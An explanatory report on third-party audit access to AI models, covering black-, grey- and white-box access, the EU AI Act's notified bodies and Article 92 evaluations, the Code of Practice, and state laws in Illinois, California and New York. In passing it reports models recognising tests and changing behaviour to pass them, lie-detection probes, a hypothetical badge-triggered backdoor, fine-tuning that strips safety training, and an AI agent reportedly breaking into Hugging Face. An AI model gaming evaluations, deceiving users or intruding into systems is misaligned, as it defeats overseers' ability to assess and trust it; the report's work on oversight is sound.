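# Third-party audit access to AI models: who may audit, on what terms, and how access is vetted

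## What is a third-party audit of an AI model, and what can an auditor be shown?

In a third-party audit of an AI model, a body independent of the developer checks the model or the developer's practices and claims. The developer is the company that builds the model, which may be a large company such as OpenAI or a small vendor of office software. Outside checks are routine in other industries, where accountants examine company books and laboratories test toys. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or the food supply.

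Much of what an auditor would like to examine is secret. Anyone can type questions into a public chatbot, but very few people outside the company can see the data it learned from, the minutes of the meeting that approved its release, or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that calls for audits often leave open what the auditor may see. The question has become more pressing since September 2026, when executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

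### Audits, evaluations and other checks

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. An audit is broader and may include evaluations. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Some of that work is verification, which means confirming a particular statement, such as how much computing power a training run used. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that the auditor needs formal access to the system and that the audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so a list of test scores alone would not qualify.

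Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications and recommends an interview for everyone above a cut-off, and rejected applicants suspect that it marks women down. If the vendor's own staff investigate, that is a first-party audit. An employer thinking of buying the software can also test it, or pay someone to. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classes such a check by a contractual counterparty as a second-party audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) warns that both arrangements may carry a conflict of interest in exposing weaknesses. A government inspector has the backing of the state, which can compel answers and punish the vendor. A third-party auditor is independent but has no such power of its own, and sees what a law or a contract entitles it to see.

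Writers disagree about whether an auditor hired by the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contract with the developer, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also exclude hired auditors. Raji and colleagues apply the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically for the audit, and include some regulators. Developers usually grant inside access through private contracts, so under the strict definition almost no third-party audits of the leading models would go beyond public information. The wider definition, which includes paid auditors if they are independent, is more useful, but it makes proof of independence important.

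### What makes a regime risk-based

A risk-based regime is a set of rules whose duties grow with the risk assigned to an AI use, a model or a developer. Such rules might attach almost no duties to a spam filter and many to a model that screens job applicants. Lawmakers have made different choices about which of these to classify by risk: uses, models or developers.

One option is to sort systems by use. The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as biometrics, hiring or credit. The hiring model is therefore high-risk, however small its vendor. New York City applies the same idea to hiring alone. As Cen and Alur explain, its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

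Sorting AI models by use works poorly for a model that can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions. The AI Act has a separate category for such models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which covers those so capable or so widely used that their failures could harm the whole European Union.

Some American states look at the size of the company instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, singles out large frontier developers, companies that exceed 10^26 operations in training computation and $500 million in annual revenue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such companies. Size is easy to measure but is only a proxy for danger. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier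 AI by its capabilities, because these bear more directly on risk than computing power or money spent.

The choice of category also affects what the auditor does. In New York the auditor compares how a tool treats different groups of applicants. In Illinois the auditor reports whether a company has complied with the law's safety requirements and assesses its internal controls, mostly by reading documents and talking to people.

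### Opening the model itself

Auditors describe their access to a model with three terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to being allowed to crash-test a car, and white-box access to being allowed to inspect every component as well.

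The first kind of access is to the model's outputs. For the hiring model, the auditor submits applications and records which applicants it recommends for an interview. Submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex tests directly for bias, and submitting large batches shows the average gap. Suppose the software recommends 30% of men and 18% of women, a gap of 12 percentage points. A sample of 100 applications from each group measures that gap with a standard error of about 6 points, so the measured gap could easily be 6 or 18 points. With 10,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. Sharing outputs reveals comparatively little about the model, although a determined outsider can use them to train a rival model or extract some of the training data.

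Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum for a meaningful audit, since it yields evidence about the same model that people will face. They add that a model, unlike a human recruiter, cannot misreport its preferences to the auditor, but this is too generous to the developer, who can misreport the model's responses. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An automated detector given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing at spotting the substitution.

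Output probabilities are the numbers behind a model's answer. In the interview example, an auditor who sees only the decision can't tell whether a rejected woman scored 0.49 or 0.12. Seeing the score can reveal a bias that was not quite large enough to change the decision. For a language model, the output probabilities are those of each possible next word, and an evaluator can use them to estimate behaviour directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. By sharing them, the developer gives up some secrecy about the model's design. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used such probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture.

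Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers may hide this reasoning text from users. If the vendor built its hiring software on such a model, an auditor could look in the text for signs that a gap in employment after childbirth counted against an applicant. The text can also help an auditor tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it. It can suggest what to investigate but does not prove how a model reached a decision, because the explanations that language models give often do not match the process that produced their decisions. A competitor could also use the text for training if the developer shares it.

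An auditor can also be given versions of the model with the safeguards removed. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and place filters around them, and an auditor who tests only the finished product cannot study the filter and the model separately. The hiring vendor, for example, might have added a filter that evens out the scores of men and women. Testing a version without it would show whether the underlying model is fair or whether the scores are even only because of the filter, which matters if the filter fails on unusual applications. With a powerful general model, a malicious evaluator could ask the unguarded version for help with a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues note.

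An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, can test which earlier behaviors return. For example, an employer might fine-tune the hiring model on its own past decisions, and the auditor can check whether this brings back an old bias. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. The auditor's notes are therefore a hazard for the developer, since a record of which examples broke the safeguards is close to a set of instructions for breaking them.

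Internal activity means the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. Suppose the vendor deletes each applicant's sex before scoring. The auditor can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to guess the applicant's sex from the model's internal activity alone. If a good probe fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the model is not discriminating by sex. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about testing whether a chatbot panders to a user's politics. A successful probe is weaker evidence of discrimination, because a model can carry information that does not affect its decision. The developer's worry is that someone who collects enough internal data may be able to recover parts of the weights.

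With the weights themselves, the auditor can do all of this and also calculate which small changes to an application would flip the decision, which an outsider has to find by trial and error. It can also alter parts of the model to see what they do. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any analysis on the weights but cannot take them away.

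Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to raw reasoning text and to model versions without safeguards as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues call access to reasoning text grey-box. Retraining a model on the auditor's own data is white-box for Casper's group and grey-box for Charnock's. An audit report that gives only the label, or one of the numbered access levels that some of these researchers propose, does not tell the reader exactly what the auditor had access to.

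### Data, documents, logs and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a model was developed, which the other kinds of access don't include. For the hiring model, this information may explain a bias that testing can only detect.

Training data can point an auditor to a likely cause of a model's behavior, such as a decade of hires at firms that mostly took on men. It does not prove the cause, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on the developer's other choices. Cen and Alur conclude that data alone is rarely enough for a rigorous audit. Sharing the data can also expose personal information, as well as selection and filtering methods that a competitor would like to copy.

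Internal documents record those other choices. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula early might have made the company justify it. Documents also show what a developer knew and when, which can't be learned from a model's behaviour and is relevant to blame under much of American law. This gives companies a reason to be nervous about sharing them. Companies may also want to protect their training methods, which are arguably their most valuable intellectual property, and full records of safety tests, which may describe weaknesses nobody has fixed yet.

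Logs record what the system did in use. New York's rules require bias audits to use such historical data, and allow invented test applications only when there is too little of it. Auditors also may not infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so if an employer never asked for these details, even a large set of logs may be of little use to the audit. Logs of real applicants also contain a lot of personal data, and the developer is responsible if they leak.

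Auditors can interview staff to learn how a procedure works in practice. For example, the vendor's manual may require a bias test before every update, but the engineer responsible may remember two updates that went out without one. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of information ranging from structured interviews with executives to attending meetings and talking casually with employees. These activities take up staff time, and an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

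### From a hiring model to a frontier chatbot

For the hiring model, an auditor can answer the main question with enough outputs. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, training a separate network to estimate each gap. When the estimating network was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Giving it access to the classifiers' internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy models with five inputs each, but the reason should hold more widely: a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

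For a frontier chatbot, one of the most capable general-purpose models, the auditor has other questions. These are whether it could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. The auditor cannot answer them from average results, and a single failure among millions of conversations may be what matters. The chatbot's refusals hide what it can do, so access to a version without safeguards is far more important than it was for the hiring model. Evaluators also told NPR they were concerned that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

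Access to internal activity is more useful here. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open language models and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 example conversations without access to the internals scored 0.90. Probes with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. But on kinds of lie absent from their training, even the probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. An auditor with that access would still want to see the developer's own test results and incident logs, and to interview the people who decided to release the model.

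## What access do European Union laws give auditors?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers the hiring model and the frontier chatbot in separate chapters. A hiring tool is a high-risk system, so someone must check it against a list of requirements before it goes on sale, much as EU law requires for medical devices. A frontier chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand to examine.

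A vendor will be able to sell hiring software in Europe without first showing it to any outsider, whereas the Commission can require the developer of a frontier model to grant as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring software start in December 2027 at the earliest.

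### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. Sometimes the developer carries it out alone, which is called internal control. Otherwise it is carried out by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess whether products meet EU rules. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* sets out which systems need which procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, changed the rules for regulated products and postponed the dates.

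| System | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the Act's other listed sensitive uses, except biometrics | The developer alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer alone or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the developer has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
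| Products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act may require a notified body. The category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by their physical traits or try to recognise their emotions. The requirement depends on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows a complete set can choose to assess itself, so fewer biometric systems will need an outside assessor as the standards organisations finish the standards. If a standard carries an official restriction, the notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part.

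For regulated products, the assessment required by the product's own law also covers the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarified that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. It also removed machinery from this group, and the Commission will add the AI requirements for machines to the law on machinery.

Under these rules, the vendor of the hiring tool examines its own procedures and documentation and decides whether they meet the requirements. It must do this again after a substantial modification. It can hire an outside auditor but does not have to. New York City is stricter than the AI Act on this point because it requires bias audits.

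An applicant who suspects discrimination has only indirect routes to the vendor's records. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the vendor's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the public regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't already hold the documents a body needs, it must ask the vendor for them. This route gives the body documents and information, but not the right to test the model.

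The Commission could extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other listed uses by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states, acting through the Council, object. It would first have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The requirements were originally due to apply to hiring tools and biometric systems on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which delayed them, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Formally, the delay covers only the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements and the developers' duties. Article 43 is in a later section that the amendment doesn't mention, but an assessor has little to do until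 the requirements apply.

A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that type and model with no new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years, although vendors who update their products often may lose the exemption quickly. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they qualify for this exemption.

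### What a notified body may see

Suppose a company sells stadiums a face-recognition system that picks out banned supporters as the crowd comes in. If no harmonised standard or official substitute exists when the requirements begin to apply, the company must have the system assessed by a notified body of its choice. If the system is meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. The assessment follows *Annex VII* (European Commission online text), which gives the assessor access to the system in stages.

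The company first gives the notified body the technical documentation for the AI system and a description of its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing its products. The notified body then judges whether those procedures meet the Act's requirements and gives its reasons.

Where relevant, the notified body also gets full access to the data that the company used to train, validate and test the system, but only as far as its task requires. It may work remotely, under security safeguards. For the stadium system, it could count how many training photographs show older people or people with dark skin, or check whether any test photographs were also in the training set, which would inflate the test results.

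The notified body can then ask for more evidence or more tests, for example to see how the system performs in rain, poor light or a crowd wearing hats and scarves. If the developer's own tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, so it no longer relies on the developer's account of how the system performs.

The notified body may access the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only if this is necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for its request, and EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

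This restriction does little to stop a notified body from finding out most of what a stadium's visitors would want to know. If the system wrongly matches one face in every 1,000, a crowd of 40,000 produces about 40 false alarms. A notified body can measure the rate of false matches, and compare it between groups of people, by running photographs through the system. Experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho on small classifiers suggest the same conclusion.

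The last-resort rule works best when an assessor already has a specific suspicion, so hidden faults are harder to catch. If a dishonest contractor trained the system never to match anyone wearing a particular badge, every test would come back clean unless the testers happened to include the badge. A notified body with clean tests would struggle to argue that its other methods were insufficient, and so might never get the access that could expose the fault.

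If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons, and if the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the company must report planned changes that could affect compliance, let the notified body into the premises where it designs and tests its systems, and undergo periodic audits, which may include new tests. Access to the premises is routine, but the notified body needs special grounds to look inside the model.

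When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf.

### What the Commission can demand from a frontier developer

The rules for general-purpose models do not set out such a series of steps. *Article 92*, as published online by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model for either of two purposes. The Office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents and information it requested are insufficient. It can also investigate risks to the Union as a whole from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may use its own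 staff or appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new chatbot is much better at breaking into computer networks than its developer has reported. It may begin with a "structured dialogue" under the Act, asking the company about its internal tests and safeguards. Before it evaluates the model, it must consult the European AI Board, which brings together the member states. The Commission can then issue a formal request for access that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

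Article 92 itself mentions only access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is far more specific. Under its Article 2, the Commission may ask for:

- access through a programming interface, or internal access at the company
- the source code and the model weights
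- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

Under the regulation, access may also include every level that the developer grants its employees, and may go further. In practice, this covers everything from black-box to white-box access. Evaluators could test a version of the suspected hacking model without safeguards, read its internal activity during an attack, and alter parts of it to see what changes.

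A developer could provide a model but make it so slow, or cap the number of queries so tightly, that nobody could test it properly. The regulation therefore lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and it bars the developer from imposing constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

More unusually, the Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could track what the evaluators do. If the developer could read the evaluators' questions in its logs, it could train the model to pass them or work out what the regulator suspects. But logs also help protect the model. Charnock and colleagues list records of who connected to a server, and what they did there, among the safeguards that can make deeper access secure. Without logs, the developer would have less chance of noticing if an evaluator's account were compromised while it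 had access to the weights. The regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, but it contains no guidance on how to balance this against the risk of theft.

The access must also be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a question about political bias would not obviously justify a demand for access to the hosting infrastructure. The developer can ask for more time and can object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. Developers won few concessions on access during the drafting, at least on the main points. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the March draft already covered weights and hosting infrastructure. But the final version gave companies at least 21 days to answer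 preliminary findings against them, up from 14.

Article 92 lets the Commission examine general-purpose models, but it does not provide for entering offices or interviewing staff. The Omnibus gives the AI Office these powers to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbot products. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question employees, and the AI Office may appoint outside auditors to help it.

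Outside researchers have no right to apply for access under Article 92. An academic who finds that a chatbot gives alarming advice about explosives can tell the AI Office, but cannot use the article to obtain the model's weights or a version without safeguards. The Commission decides whether to open an evaluation, and the academic gets access only if the Commission appoints them as one of its experts. This makes Article 92 closer to a government inspection than to the independent audits many researchers have in mind.

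### Fines, and whether the Commission has used the power

A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Similar fines apply to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an interim measure if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

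Before these powers took effect, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

The first formal step came in August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. One group of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations. Another went to more than 30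 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

No request for access to a model under Article 92 seems to have become public by early December 2026. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may escalate to an evaluation if the answers it receives are inadequate. It must follow that order when checking compliance, but it can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for answers. It had an obvious occasion to do so, because an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, in July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

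The Commission responded publicly with a warning on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their models under control. He said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. About four of those months have now passed. The Commission may have made a confidential request, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the power has gone unused.

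### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission may never use its Article 92 power on a given model. The closest thing to a routine outside check is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

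Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for such risks, with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exemption depends on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". This can be either a model that has gone through the Code's full risk assessment or one that was on the market before July 2025, if the developer knows enough about how that older model works and it meets the chapter's other conditions. An older model could therefore qualify even if nobody outside the company had ever evaluated it. The exemption suits minor updates and should be hard to claim for a model with a new and dangerous ability.

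The second exemption depends on how hard a developer has to look for a qualified evaluator. The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, recommended that outside assessment be the default and that a developer be excused only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. It accepted that there were still few evaluators, but argued that a firm rule would give new ones the certainty to enter the market. A loose rule would discourage them, since developers could cite a shortage that their own lack of demand had helped create.

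To qualify, evaluators need relevant technical expertise, which may be academic or professional, and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. They must also be independent, which the chapter defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The definition does not expressly rule out a paid contract, but it sets no threshold for the share of income from one company that would make an evaluator dependent on it.

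The chapter is vaguest about access. The Future of Life Institute lists examples of what evaluators might receive, including the model's internal activity, its output scores, its reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice.

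The chapter's glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, so the developers' own practices help set the standard by which the AI Office would judge them. Charnock and colleagues match the three kinds of measure to three levels of access, and equate current best practice with black-box access and minimal information.

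Suppose the developer of the hacking model has signed the Code and hires an outside firm to evaluate the model before release. The firm asks for three weeks of access to a version without safeguards, including its internal activity. The developer offers five days with the safeguarded version, through a programming interface. The developer can argue that this is best practice because its competitors do the same. The firm can reply that the access is not suitable for the purpose because refusals will hide much of what the model can do. The firm has the better argument, because the definition requires suitability whichever option the developer follows. But the Code sets no fixed minimum, and the developer could look for a less demanding evaluator. Under Article 92, by contrast, the Commission decides who tests the model and what they need.

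A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, which saves paperwork, but the Omnibus's preamble notes that such codes do not create a presumption of compliance. The AI Office can still question a signatory's choice of evaluator or test the model itself.

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories of the Code in August 2025. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that matters for external evaluators. The list does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, or Meta, which refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that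 it manages systemic risks, and the Commission can demand access to its models under Article 92, as it can for signatories.

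## What access do laws in the United States and other countries give auditors?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its rules for frontier developers have come from the states. California passed the first such law in September 2025, and New York followed. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is similar but adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Two proposals, one in Congress and one from the California government, would give outsiders more access to developers.

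| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check of developers | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | A redacted audit report |
| California SB 53 | Law | None required | No audit report |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | None required | No audit report |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly audit of compliance, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed body | The licensed body's full report |
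| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Continuing assessment by licensed bodies | Unredacted findings |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold and fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations, so a company can't stay under these thresholds by selling through a subsidiary or splitting its training into stages. A laboratory that spends billions on research but earns almost nothing is not a large frontier developer, however capable its models are. The location of its headquarters makes no difference. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois.

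The auditor checks compliance with only Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. Section 10 also requires a report on each new model and summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models the developer uses internally. It forbids misleading statements about any of this.

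The Act's text gives the audit a narrower scope than Levi and colleagues describe, since they say it covers the developer's obligations under the Act in general. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in sections the audit does not cover. An auditor would look at the company's procedure for handling incidents, because the framework must describe one, but would not have to check that the company reported every incident to the state.

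A developer whose model is good at hacking might promise in its framework that specialists will test each new model for three weeks before release. An auditor who asks for the test records and finds that the specialists had only nine days must report this deviation if it is material. But if the developer had promised nine days, it would have complied, even if nine days is far too short to find out what the model can do. The Act requires developers to describe their risk thresholds and safeguards but does not specify how strict these must be.

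The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This clearly covers documents such as the test records, but it is less clear whether it covers the model. The audit provisions do not mention the model's weights, its internal activity or versions without safeguards, nor do they expressly let the auditor interview staff. The auditor could easily justify interviews, however, because the audit must assess how much authority the senior people responsible for safety really have.

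A dispute is more likely over testing. If the framework states that the developer's filters stop 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the developer can hand over its own test results, but a sceptical auditor would rather send the requests itself. The auditor would then have to persuade the developer that a working copy of the model counts as "materials" and that the audit cannot reasonably be done without it. The European Commission would get access much more easily, because its implementing regulation explicitly lists the model weights and the hosting infrastructure.

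The developer can also restrict note-taking, forbid copying or removing documents, and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The Act allows such security terms to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but does not require the developer to choose the least restrictive terms that would work. An auditor who has read 2,000 pages of test logs without taking notes will find it hard to write a detailed report or to defend it if the developer disputes a finding.

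The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. The Act does not expressly require a list of what the developer refused to provide, so readers may have to infer any refusals from the description of the information reviewed.

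Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state attorney general. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

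State officials can ask the developer for access to the report, but that version may contain the same redactions, and the Act does not give officials a right to an unredacted copy on request. In the hacking example, the attorney general might learn that the company deviated from its testing policy but not which model was involved or what the specialists had no time to test. The Act does exempt any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters foresaw that officials might obtain one, for example during a lawsuit.

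A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest it is a much smaller share. The Act sets no separate penalty for withholding materials from an auditor. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials doesn't meet the law's requirement, but a court would have to agree. A company also violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, so an auditor's finding that it did so can lead directly to enforcement.

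The first audits may have little history to examine, because the Illinois duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### How California dropped its audit requirement

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has followed the same template since it was amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's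 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither law has an audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

These disclosures can still help outsiders. A company risks a penalty for a misleading statement if it claims extensive outside testing when an evaluator had only two days with a public chatbot. Researchers can also compare the reports to see which developers give evaluators access. But neither law helps an evaluator whom a company turns away.

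California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. The Illinois law has no such provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to suggest a new approach.

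An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's drafters removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

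New York also dropped the third-party oversight that advocates had wanted, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). Illinois passed its audit requirement ten months after California dropped its own. By then, at least some developers were willing to accept one. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, and Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

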